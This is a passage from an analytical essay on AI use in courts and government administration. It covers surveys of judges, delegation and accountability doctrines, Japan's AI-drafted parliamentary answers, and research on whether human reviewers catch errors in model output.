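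About 62% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. More had used Westlaw's AI research features, which are built for lawyers, than ChatGPT (38.4% versus 28.6%). Legal research was the most common purpose (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%), and few used AI for tasks close to the judgment itself.

| Use | Share of 110 judges |
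|---|---|
| Conduct legal research | 30.0% |
| Review documents | 15.5% |
| Draft documents not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Inform decisions | 4.5% |
| Edit documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Draft documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Make decisions | 1.8% |

The last figure represents two judges. Nothing shows what they meant by it, and they may have had scheduling in mind.

The judges have very different rules on AI in their chambers. A third permit it, and 7.4% of all judges both permit and encourage it. 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a ban, and 24.1% have no official policy. 39.8% of judges said other people in their chambers used AI for legal research, but several said they did not know what their staff did. One described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on a question she had already researched, and found that ten of the eleven cases it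 cited were fake.

These figures are rough. With 110 answers, chance alone could move the research figure by eight or nine percentage points in either direction, and judges who dislike AI or feel awkward about using it may have ignored the email. Only six appeals judges replied. Fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" even though they had reported using one of the tools a few questions earlier. Jaitley and colleagues suggest an oversight or very occasional use. Some judges may also not count using a search box with AI in it as using AI, which would make every figure here too low.

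### Four tasks near the boundary

A rule that reserves "decision-making" for people is easy to apply to a verdict but harder to apply to the work leading up to it.

Delegating a judgment's procedural history, the account of who filed what and when, is reasonable only if someone in chambers checks the draft against the court's own list of filings. The history looks like the safest part of a judgment to delegate, and drafting it is close to what Wingate's clerk was doing. None of the permanent grounds applies strongly, because the facts are already on the record and both sides know them. But if the draft omits a party's objection, the judge may conclude that the party never objected and has lost the right to.

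Jury instructions tell jurors what law to apply. Many American courts keep standard texts, and a model that fits one to the names and charges in a case is mostly editing. But the judge should choose which instructions to give. Whether the jury hears about self-defence, for example, is a legal ruling that may settle the verdict. Using a model to draft instructions is also safer than using one to draft a judgment, because lawyers normally see proposed instructions and can object before the jury hears them, whereas the parties see a judgment's wording only once they have won or lost.

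Something similar is true of using a model to write questions for a hearing. Jaitley and colleagues put this use in their "decision making" category, along with informing and making decisions, and by their numbers, at least five of the judges do it. The model's choice of questions may lead the judge away from a weak point that nobody then explores. But when a judge asks a model's question aloud, both sides can answer it, so asking about the mould estimate is much fairer than relying on it in private. The judge would still do well to read the file and write some questions before looking at the model's.

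Deciding novel legal questions comes closest to the core functions reserved for people. Courts usually guard against a model's errors by verifying its answers, but a new question has no settled answer to check against. A judge can look up a filing deadline, whereas an answer about whether an old statute covers a new kind of contract can be well argued and contradict no existing source. The judge is also partly making law in such a case, so the decision needs legal authority as well as accuracy. American appeals courts often benefit from seeing lower courts disagree about a new question. If a hundred chambers ask the same model, they may all get the same answer and take their agreement as evidence that it is correct, and no single judge would notice the problem. A judge can avoid much of this by using the model to collect arguments on each side and inviting the parties to respond to any they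 missed.

### Judges already sign other people's drafts

Law clerks write first drafts of many American judgments. The parties cannot see or answer the clerk's memo, and they cannot tell which parts of the judgment the judge wrote. A sceptic can fairly ask why a draft becomes improper when software writes it.

The comparison with clerks does weaken two of the grounds for excluding models. If the right to answer forbade every private influence on a judge, it would forbid clerks. If reasons had to record the judge's own thoughts in the judge's own words, many existing judgments would fail. Anyone who would exclude models on these grounds should also address the use of clerks.

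Clerks differ from language models in other ways. The judge chooses the clerk, can ask why a case is missing from the draft, and can discipline a clerk who lies about having read it. A clerk works for one judge, while one supplier's model may serve hundreds, so its tendencies would appear in all their courts at once. Clerks also owe duties of confidentiality and have careers to lose. But Grassley told the Senate that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, and that judges' names go on their orders: "The buck stops with them." By that standard, judges are equally responsible for orders drafted by a clerk or a model and need to read both drafts with the same care.

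Drafting in itself is a poor candidate for a reserved function, and some courts already treat it as a task that can be delegated. The Superior Court of Québec ran a pilot from December 2025 to March 2026 with 22 volunteers, about 11% of its judges (Superior Court of Québec, *Evaluation Report*, 2026). They could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for deliberation (Millán, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, 2025). The court ran the pilot partly because several judges were already using such tools on their own without oversight (Superior Court of Québec, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026).

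Drafting is harder to separate from deliberating than the pilot's rules suggest. While writing a decision, a judge may find that the argument does not work and change the result. This is less likely when the judge edits a fluent draft. The rules can sensibly reserve for judges the work that must come before the draft. For example, the English guidance requires judges always to read the underlying documents, and the *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Activities* of Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, provide that the judge who examined a case decides it.

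### Models compared with sitting judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal in a simulated war crimes case that other researchers had earlier put to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model rule more like the judges, but none worked.

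*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer model, GPT-5, and compared it with 61 federal judges. This time the case was about a car accident, and the outcome depended on which state's law applied. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases.

If accuracy means following the law as written, the model already outperforms the judges on this kind of question, so accuracy is not a reason to reserve such decisions for people. But judging involves more than following rules. The experiments can't show whether a judge who departs from precedent for a sympathetic defendant is biased or is using the discretion that the law gives judges to avoid an unjust result. They also test the model where it is likely to do best. The researchers supplied fixed facts and had a legal answer in mind, so the model never had to decide whether a nervous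 witness was lying, and no party could object to its reasoning. The results are strong evidence against the view that models cannot do legal analysis. They are much weaker evidence against reserving decisions for people on grounds of authority, independence and the right to answer, which do not concern the quality of the analysis.

### Work that contractors may not do

Executive agencies have their own, older category of reserved functions, known in US law as inherently governmental functions. A 1998 statute defines such a function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Agencies may not hire a company to do it, even if the company would do it better. A 2011 policy letter from OMB's procurement office lists examples such as commanding troops, deciding agency policy, and selecting people for federal jobs.

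The doctrine has faced the same difficulty as the principal-basis test. An agency may pay a contractor to gather information or develop options for an official who decides, but under the 2011 letter the contractor's work must not be so extensive, or so close to a finished product, that it pre-empts the official's decision. An official who receives one polished option on the day of the deadline has very little left to decide. The same test is useful for a model's output, and it can be applied without knowing what the official was thinking.

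Together, the two sets of rules produce odd results. The 2011 letter classifies drafting replies to members of Congress as inherently governmental, so an agency cannot contract it out. But an employee who asks a chatbot to draft the same reply breaks no rule of this kind, because the employee still performs the task and the model counts as a tool. Similarly, a company may not select federal recruits, but OPM's memorandum allows its software to score applicants if an official reviews the applications.

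Treating contractors and language models differently makes sense if the doctrine of inherently governmental functions is about loyalty and control. A contractor's staff answer to an employer with its own interests, whereas an official can discard a model's draft without asking anyone. The distinction makes less sense once the official stops reading the drafts. The text then comes from a product that a company designed and can alter, and no public employee exercises judgment over it, which is the situation the doctrine exists to prevent. Reclassifying the model as a contractor would be a clumsy solution, since it would also forbid help with a harmless acknowledgement letter. An agency could instead use its list of inherently governmental functions to find the tasks where it matters most that the official reviewing a model's draft has read the file and knows enough to write something different.

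## Who answers for delegated work

An official who adopts a model's draft usually has to answer for it. Support staff in the Washington, DC, courts answer for the accuracy of whatever they produce with AI, and many institutions likewise say that the human remains responsible. This principle is incomplete because accountability covers four different things, and an institution can secure one without the others.

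Suppose a language model's summary of a village association's grant application leaves out the second year of accounts. The grants officer refuses the application because the accounts appear incomplete, and signs the refusal letter.

| Meaning of accountability | What the association would ask | Does "the human remains responsible" secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal responsibility | Whose act was the refusal? | Yes. It was the department's, through its officer |
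| Duty to explain | Why did we lose? | Partly. The officer can give a reason, but it is wrong |
| Power to correct | Who can reopen our file and repair the summariser? | No. The officer may be unable to do either |
| Exposure to sanction | Who faces consequences for carelessness? | Yes, for the officer, but perhaps for nobody else |

The rule is most useful for legal responsibility, because it stops an institution from blaming the software. Air Canada tried something like this after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

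The rule does much less to get mistakes corrected. The department can discipline the officer, but another unit probably chose the summariser and a company maintains it. If the tool omits accounts in an unusual format from every file, warning one officer doesn't fix the defect for the others.

### Acting in a minister's name

Governments had to settle who answers for delegated work long before they had computers. In Britain, much of the answer comes from a 1943 Court of Appeal case about a factory. The wartime government had requisitioned it from a company called Carltona under a power that belonged to the minister, but an official had signed the order. The owners argued that this made the order invalid. The court disagreed and held that an official's act counts as the minister's own. It said that "public business could not be carried on if that were not the case" (quoted by Illingworth in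 *Medieval institutions*).

Lawyers distinguish this Carltona principle from formal delegation of a legal power. A delegate exercises the power in their own right, while an official acting under Carltona exercises it on the minister's behalf, which is why the Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* also calls it the "alter ego" principle. The minister answers to Parliament for what the official did, and for any decision to give the work to someone too junior.

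The principle has limits. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions principles and recent perspectives* describes a case about police conditions on a demonstration. The court applied similar reasoning but added that an official's seniority should suit the nature of the power. Ministers must also exercise some powers personally. Parpworth (2020), in *Held to account*, discusses the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams, who was detained without trial in the 1970s under a junior minister's order. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that the secretary of state had to consider such an order personally, so the detention had been unlawful.

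A model cannot take an official's place in the chain of accountability, however accurate it is, because it does not hold a post under the minister. Officials' superiors can ask them to explain what they did and move them to other work if the explanation is poor. Officials can also object in writing to an instruction they think is unlawful.

Ministers choose software as well as staff, and could answer to Parliament for a bad choice of either, which is a good reason to question them about what they buy. But this doesn't explain how a court would apply the requirement of seniority to a model, which has no grade. A test score could show that a model knows more benefits law than most officials, but seniority also reflects how much authority a department has entrusted to someone, which no test of the model can measure.

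Parliament has legislated when it wanted machines to make decisions. The Social Security Act 1998 allows decisions to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". This clause would have been largely unnecessary if the Carltona principle, which lets officials make decisions on a minister's behalf, already covered computers. The clause still requires an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation.

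Without a statute of that kind, an official usually adopts the model's text. The law then attributes the official's decision to the minister as before, and the model is only a tool. Illingworth thinks the Carltona principle risks becoming irrelevant as governments adopt AI. The risk is real if officials adopt text without considering it, because the law would then attribute to the minister a judgment that nobody had made.

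British ministers have described their departments' use of AI in fairly general terms. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, said in April 2026 that his department's officials used approved tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot across their work, and that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The minister should answer to Parliament for a Copilot draft whether a minister or an official used the tool.

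### Japan's parliamentary answers

A minister answering a question in parliament is directly accountable because the person who asked is in the room. In Japan, a model now helps write some of these answers. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*, Hisashi Matsumoto, then the digital minister, announced the plan in April 2026 and said he wanted to be among the first to use it. The following month, in a plenary session of the upper house, a lawmaker asked him how much AI had contributed to that day's reply. Matsumoto said that Gennai, the government's AI platform, had drafted the answer he was giving. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that he could not quantify AI's share of the work. Staff had produced the draft with Gennai and checked the facts before he reviewed and approved it.

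The reason for using AI to draft parliamentary answers is the long hours officials work. *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞 on the drafting app that the Digital Agency released as a prototype on 30 October, cites a government survey covering the parliamentary budget committees between 27 February and 7 April 2026. On an average sitting day, officials could not start on the last answer until 18:28, and they finished the whole set at 1:27 the next morning.

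Gennai could already search past parliamentary answers. In the Digital Agency's example, from *Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026), an official asks whether a baby's identity card needs a photograph. The search app tries several words for "baby", finds the relevant exchanges in the parliamentary record, and reports that only infants under one are exempt. The official can check this by opening the record.

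The new app goes further by analysing a lawmaker's question, suggesting what to clarify with the lawmaker, searching documents that officials have loaded, and writing one or more drafts. It also predicts follow-up questions and looks for contradictions with earlier answers. According to 日本時事新聞, the Digital Agency says the app does not replace officials' scrutiny or final judgment.

| Stage | Who does it | What they can answer for |
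|---|---|---|
| Draft | The app, at an official's request | The official can answer for the documents and instructions supplied |
| Check | Officials, using the source documents | Facts, wording and consistency with past answers and policy |
| Agree and approve | Officials in the ministries concerned | Whether the text states the government's position |
| Answer | The minister or another designated speaker | Everything said in the chamber |

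This is close to how the work ran before, which is an advantage because lawmakers don't need a new theory of responsibility. They can still question the minister and criticise a bad answer. The arrangement is less secure in the middle stages, for three reasons.

Drafting an answer can involve making policy. Jiji Press's *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026) describes an app with a "policy explanation" mode and a "political judgment" mode. According to the article, the modes adjust the writing style, the second to reflect political considerations. But if a lawmaker asks whether a tax will rise, "we have no plans to raise it" and "we will consider all options" are different positions, and newspapers would report them differently. An official who treats the choice between them as a matter of style could let the model choose the government's position.

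Officials can save finished answers in the app's library, where they become reference material for later drafts. This helps a government stay consistent, but it can also preserve mistakes. If an official missed a wrong figure, it would come back as a past government answer, and the contradiction check might flag the correct figure as inconsistent. Officials would need to trace an answer to the original statistics or law, not only to a minister's earlier statement.

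The app can't make lawmakers send their questions earlier. It can shorten the seven hours that follow, but staff will spend some of the time saved checking the draft. Matsumoto argued that staff would have more time for detailed checks. They might instead go home earlier, which would be reasonable but would not improve the answers. The Digital Agency is testing the app during the autumn session before full release in January 2027. The evidence published so far is mostly about whether officials like the app. In a survey of people who had tried the prototype, about 80% of respondents wanted to use it. It would be more useful to know how many errors the checks catch and how long they take.

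How much a minister's responsibility for an answer means also depends on the parliamentary setting. At a press conference in June, Matsumoto said that ministers read prepared answers in plenary sessions, whereas in committee he spoke in his own words. He also said the government should avoid using AI text unchanged as far as possible, according to SendTech Times' *Japan's Gennai AI Push Tests Public-Sector Guardrails For Diet Answers*. A minister who does not understand an answer can read it aloud without anyone noticing, but would find it much harder to handle follow-up questions. Committee questioning therefore tests, in a way that a signature does not, whether the minister has made the draft their own.

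That test would weaken if the questioners relied on AI too. Matsumoto agreed with critics that debate would lose its meaning if both sides did. In July a cross-party group of lawmakers proposed bringing AI into the secretariats of both chambers to support research and legislative work, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Lawmakers Propose AI Use for Diet Reform* (2026). Using AI to find an inconsistency in a budget could improve a question, but it would be a problem if models wrote both the question and the reply for politicians to read out.

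### Owners, records, disclosure and appeals

Most delegated work never comes before a parliament, so institutions need other ways to make someone answer for it. They mainly use named owners, records, disclosure and appeals.

Australia's policy for responsible AI requires agencies to name senior accountable officials and accountable owners. An accountable official answers for putting the policy into practice across the agency, and an accountable owner answers for one system's use and results. This division is sensible because the official who makes sure that an agency keeps a register can't know whether a particular summariser drops handwritten letters, but the summariser's owner should.

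Whether this helps the village association depends on the owner's powers. The grants officer cannot correct the problem, but an owner can if they are able to suspend the summariser, pay for a repair and have officers reopen the affected files. If the agency names an owner without these powers, it is mostly choosing in advance whom to blame.

In March 2026 the British government answered a parliamentary question about how it ensured accuracy when civil servants used AI to draft policy advice and letters. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed guidance on a new AI Knowledge Hub (which has replaced the AI Playbook), training for over 221,000 civil servants, and large pilots. These may all improve accuracy, but none identifies a person who would have to explain a bad letter.

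Records help an institution meet its duty to explain, but it first needs to know which systems it has. In 2023, Justice Melissa Perry complained in the Federal Court of Australia's *The Future of Administrative Discretions* that there was no effective way to track governments' use of automated decisions. She illustrated the danger with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that unlawfully calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes. Australia's register of AI use partly addresses her complaint.

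For a single case, automation can leave a better record than paper files. *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, points out that programmers can design automated processes to leave a good audit trail for later review. A language model's trail contains the prompt, the documents and the output, but not the reason the model left out the accounts. Asking the model afterwards produces a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with the cause. The association's lawyer could still use the log to prove that the model received the accounts and omitted them from its output, which is probably all the lawyer needs.

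Records of prompts can also become public. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on. The questions were harmless, but the release set a useful precedent for treating a minister's official exchanges with a chatbot as documents the public may request.

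Some rules require institutions to disclose that AI was involved, though often only in narrow cases, such as California's label for court publications that consist entirely of AI output. A label alone explains little. The association could not tell from "AI helped to prepare this letter" whether the model corrected the spelling or determined the result. A more informative notice would state that a model summarised the file and invite the association to ask for the summary.

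Appeals are the most useful of these means to a person who has lost something, because they can change the result. The association could win an appeal by showing that it had sent the accounts, even if it did not know that a model was involved. Disclosure can also help associations that never appealed, because others who know that the tool summarised their files can ask the department to check every file it handled.

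### When national courts have no jurisdiction

The possibility that someone will go to court backs up all these means. International organisations are usually immune from national courts, so they have to rely mostly on their own rules.

A 1946 convention protects the United Nations from lawsuits unless it agrees to waive its immunity. It also requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes, but people outside the organisation can do little to enforce this. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because of this immunity. A family that lost food aid because a UN agency's model misread its file would face the same obstacle.

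The heads of the UN's organisations endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI in 2022. Under these principles, organisations should define the purpose of an AI system, keep people in control and avoid handing life-and-death decisions to AI. They should also assign responsibility for AI-based decisions to people or legal entities, investigate harm and protect whistleblowers. The principles do not specify which office tasks are permitted or forbidden, so each organisation has to turn them into instructions for its own staff.

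On paper, the principles deal with all four meanings of accountability, and they cover how to investigate harm better than most national guidance does. But they lack an independent body that outsiders can complain to when an organisation ignores the principles.

UN staff can challenge a decision made with a model's help more easily than outsiders can. A staff member who is denied a promotion after a model has ranked the candidates can ask for an internal review and then go to the UN Dispute Tribunal, whose judgments bind the organisation. An outside applicant rejected for the same post after the same ranking generally cannot use the tribunal, because it hears claims from current and former staff.

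The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, has a similar tribunal for its employees. Outsiders who believe that a Bank-financed project has harmed them can complain to its Inspection Panel, which examines whether the Bank followed its own operational policies. If a Bank employee relied on a model's summary of an environmental study, and the summary omitted a village that a dam would flood, the villagers could complain that the Bank had failed to assess the effects on them, as its policies require. They would not have to prove anything about AI. The panel cannot hear a complaint from a company that lost a contract because a model misread its bid, since procurement is outside its remit.

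This suggests that an immune organisation can let outsiders hold it to its AI rules by tying them to a policy that an independent body already enforces. Outsiders can complain to that body about a breach of the policy, even if the policy never mentions AI, but they have no way to use a rule that appears only in a staff handbook.

### The moral crumple zone

Making an employee responsible for AI output can be unfair to them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this problem its best-known name in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, but that this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

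One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators. They believed a valve was closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they misunderstood.

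A manager might introduce a summariser and raise the daily target from ten files to forty because the tool saves time, while the rules still tell officers to read the originals. Nobody can meet the target and follow that rule. If an officer then misses an omission in a summary, the principle that "the human remains responsible" lets the department protect itself by blaming the officer for breaking the rule.

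Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that some people are careless. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The woman behind the wheel, whose job was to watch the road, had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber faced no criminal charge. Her conduct was unacceptable, even though critics could fairly ask why the company had left one person to watch an automated car for hours. The New Jersey intern who used ChatGPT despite a ban is also hard to describe as the victim of a system beyond his control. Employees would also have less reason to check AI output if they never answered for it.

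A second reply is that institutions can place responsibility with someone more senior. The Carltona principle already does this, since the minister answers in public for what an official did. But a department can still quietly punish the junior person involved.

The most convincing approach is to hold each person responsible for what they could control. The officer should answer for ignoring a warning or skipping a check they had time to do. The manager should answer for the target, and the accountable owner for a known defect left in the tool. A department can apply this before anything goes wrong by asking whether the officer has the original documents, enough time to read them, and permission to reject the model's output without justifying each rejection. If any of these is missing, the officer's signature is weak evidence of responsibility, and the department should not rely on it.

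This does not solve every case. Forty people may each make a small, reasonable choice, from the official who wrote the contract to the officer who trusted the summary, and together cause a refusal for which no one deserves much blame. The association still needs its grant reconsidered, which is a strong reason to let a department correct a mistake without first proving whose fault it was.

### What citizens think they lose

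Officials can keep formal control of a system while the public feels that control has been lost. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how descriptions of AI in government affect this sense of lost control. They used principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when a principal delegates work to an agent it cannot fully observe. The agent can be a contractor, a ministry or any AI system.

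The theory raises three worries about AI. People may be unable to understand its decisions, to challenge them, or to take the work back once officials have lost the skill to do it. The first worry corresponds to the duty to explain decisions, and the second matters because challenging a decision is one way to get it corrected. Rules on accountability cover the third worry less often, but an accountable owner can hardly suspend a tool if nobody remembers how to do the job without it.

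The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through the survey website Prolific and kept 1,198 after attention checks. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and the risk assessments used in bail decisions. Each description had five randomly assigned versions. The first described people doing the work, and the second described AI doing it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. The other three each added a paragraph about one of the worries to the second version. After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense that control was being lost, both from 1 to 7.

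The entirely favourable description of AI raised average trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points, from a starting level of 4.14.

The added worries had much larger effects. The feeling of lost control rose to 5.43 when the description mentioned dependence on AI, 5.36 when it mentioned the difficulty of challenging decisions, and 5.43 when it mentioned opacity. Trust fell below its level in the version with human officials, despite the benefits. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about one of these risks wanted the state to use less AI. (Wuttke and colleagues also report the share of people who felt a lack of control, but they give the same figure, 45.4%, for the share who wanted more AI after reading about human officials. One of the two may be a slip, so the averages are safer to use.)

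Wuttke and colleagues see a danger of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI until the public notices what it has given up. The experiment supports part of this, showing that people react badly when they learn about the risks. But it did not follow participants over time, and people who have used a reliable service for five years may react differently from people who read a paragraph about it.

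The comparison also favours human officials, because nobody read a description of them that mentioned opaque reasoning, lost files or two-year appeals. Some of the fall in trust may therefore be a response to bad news about government in general rather than to AI. The effect of the favourable description is harder to dismiss this way, because that description contained no bad news.

The three worries had almost equal effects, so the results give an institution no reason to choose better explanations over easier appeals. The researchers also did not test whether remedies help. They could have told some participants that a named official could suspend the system, or that anyone could have a person reconsider their case, and measured whether this restored participants' sense of control.

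## Whether human review catches errors

The safeguard institutions offer most often is a person who checks the output. OPM's hiring memorandum and the English guidance for judges both depend on such a check. It works only if several conditions hold at once. A grants officer may have the association's original file, time to read it and permission to reject the summary, and still miss that the summary leaves out the second year of accounts. The officer also has to know what a complete set of accounts looks like and needs a reason to check for one, which is hard to provide when the last two hundred summaries were fine.

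### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), which predates ChatGPT, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that most research found people bad at all three kinds of oversight. He also argued that requiring oversight does harm because it makes flawed tools look safe and shifts blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who operate them.

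Much of his evidence concerned automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. People follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify, and explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Freedom to overrule the machine did not reliably help either. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

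Green also questioned the reasoning in a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which accepted the use of a risk score in sentencing partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green saw no reason to use a tool if officials may use it only for results they would reach anyway. The same objection could be made to OPM's condition that an official "would reach the same result" from the source documents. OPM can reply that the tool saves time, but that is true only if checking an answer is quicker than producing one.

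The older evidence was more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledged one exception himself, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which found that staff at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A later review of experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, and the studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias. The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so its exact counts may be wrong. The results for experts are encouraging for ministries, whose reviewers usually know the subject, but an officer with a target of forty files a day has much the same incentive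 to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

People can also be selective about which advice they accept. Dutch police officers who tried a mock predictive policing system in *'Just like I thought'* trusted recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. In two other experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

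The average share of errors that reviewers catch is misleading when they accept some kinds of error more readily than others. A reviewer might catch most of a model's errors and still miss the ones that confirm a prejudice, such as a summary that describes a well-run association from a poor district as disorganised.

### What changed with language models

Green's evidence is mostly about scores and predictions. A risk score is one number, and the reviewer can add the context it lacks, but a summary replaces the reading that would have given the reviewer that context.

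Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, conclude that human review of a model's analysis is "conceptually incoherent". Using policing as their case, they argue that an officer can find a mistake in the analysis only by already knowing the right one or working it out independently, so the only officers who can verify the result are those who don't need the model. Time spent on review to make the work safer therefore reduces the time that automation saves. They add that reviewers normally treat good reasoning in a colleague's memo as some sign of a good conclusion, but a model's fluent prose removes that clue. They cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in which methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

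The argument is right about omissions, but it is weaker for statements that the reviewer can look up. Nobody can confirm that a two-page summary left out nothing important without reading the file. But if the summary includes a page reference for the association's £4,200 bank balance, a reviewer can confirm the figure in seconds, while finding it unaided might take ten minutes. Much office work consists of such statements. The time saved by reviewing a model's work instead of doing the task therefore depends on whether the typical error is a false statement or an omission.

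Experiments on people who check AI output mostly support the view that reviewers miss errors, for several reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a favourable attitude to AI, or if correcting it took extra effort, as it does when reviewers can approve output with one click.

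Skill and background may matter too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the general public switched their judgments in response to advice more often than cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did, whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study did not test the cause, and cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

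Skilled people also overrate their own checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A grants officer would make the same mistake by checking that a summary reads well and its totals add up without also counting the sets of accounts in the file.

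*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments that a human ran with a team of AI agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialist agents had introduced. The agents caught many errors themselves by reading code and logs, but the human was useful for catching errors that someone who knows physics would notice because a plot made no sense. An institution that judged reviewers only by the number of errors they caught would undervalue this contribution.

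Academic publishing provides evidence from outside the laboratory. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably invented, even though expert reviewers had approved the papers. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two and needs no special skill, so the reviewers most likely missed the invented ones because they had no reason to suspect them and had plenty of other things to read.

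None of these studies measures how many errors a benefits officer or a court clerk catches in routine work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. The experiments are good evidence that people miss errors under conditions that also occur in offices, but much weaker evidence of how many they miss there.

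### What government trials recorded

British departments have tested office assistants on thousands of staff, which should have filled this gap. The most detailed account of checking is the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave out 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. It analysed diaries in which 300 of the licence holders recorded 1,424 uses over about a week and how accurate they thought each output was.

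In the pilot, 72% of users were satisfied with the tool. Users reported hallucinations (statements the model had invented) throughout, and the evaluation found that how carefully they checked outputs varied by user and task. Staff at Britain's export credit agency also complained of inconsistent accuracy in their own trial (UKEF, 2025).

A diary records only the errors its writer noticed, so a user who reports two hallucinations may have missed others. The Department for Business and Trade also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and an analyst scored the results blind. This measures the quality of finished work better than a diary does, but eleven people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the scores do not distinguish errors the user removed from errors the model never made.

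The most common use in the diaries, with 234 entries, was transcribing or summarising a meeting. The person reviewing this output may not have the source. Someone who attended can check the minutes against memory, but colleagues who missed the meeting, and who most need the summary, have nothing to compare it with unless there is a recording.

### Three minutes a file

Whether reviewers have enough time is the easiest condition to test, because it takes only arithmetic. Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a day for checking, and the model processes 600 grant files a day. Together they have 1,800 minutes, or three minutes per file. If a full reading takes 20 minutes, they can read 90 files a day, or 15% of the total.

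Suppose also that the model makes a serious error in 2% of the files, or 12 a day. If reviewers catch 60% of these, about five wrong files still pass each day, or more than a thousand over 220 working days. The 60% is an assumption, and quite possibly too high for a three-minute review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, uses 60% as its low estimate of how often reviewers correct a real error, but that estimate covers only errors that software has already flagged.

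The table compares ways of using the same reviewers, on the assumption that a full reading catches 90% of errors.

| Plan for the day | Wrong files caught | Wrong files passed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 600 for three minutes each, catching 60% | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Read 90 random files in full | 1.6 | 10.4 | 5 |
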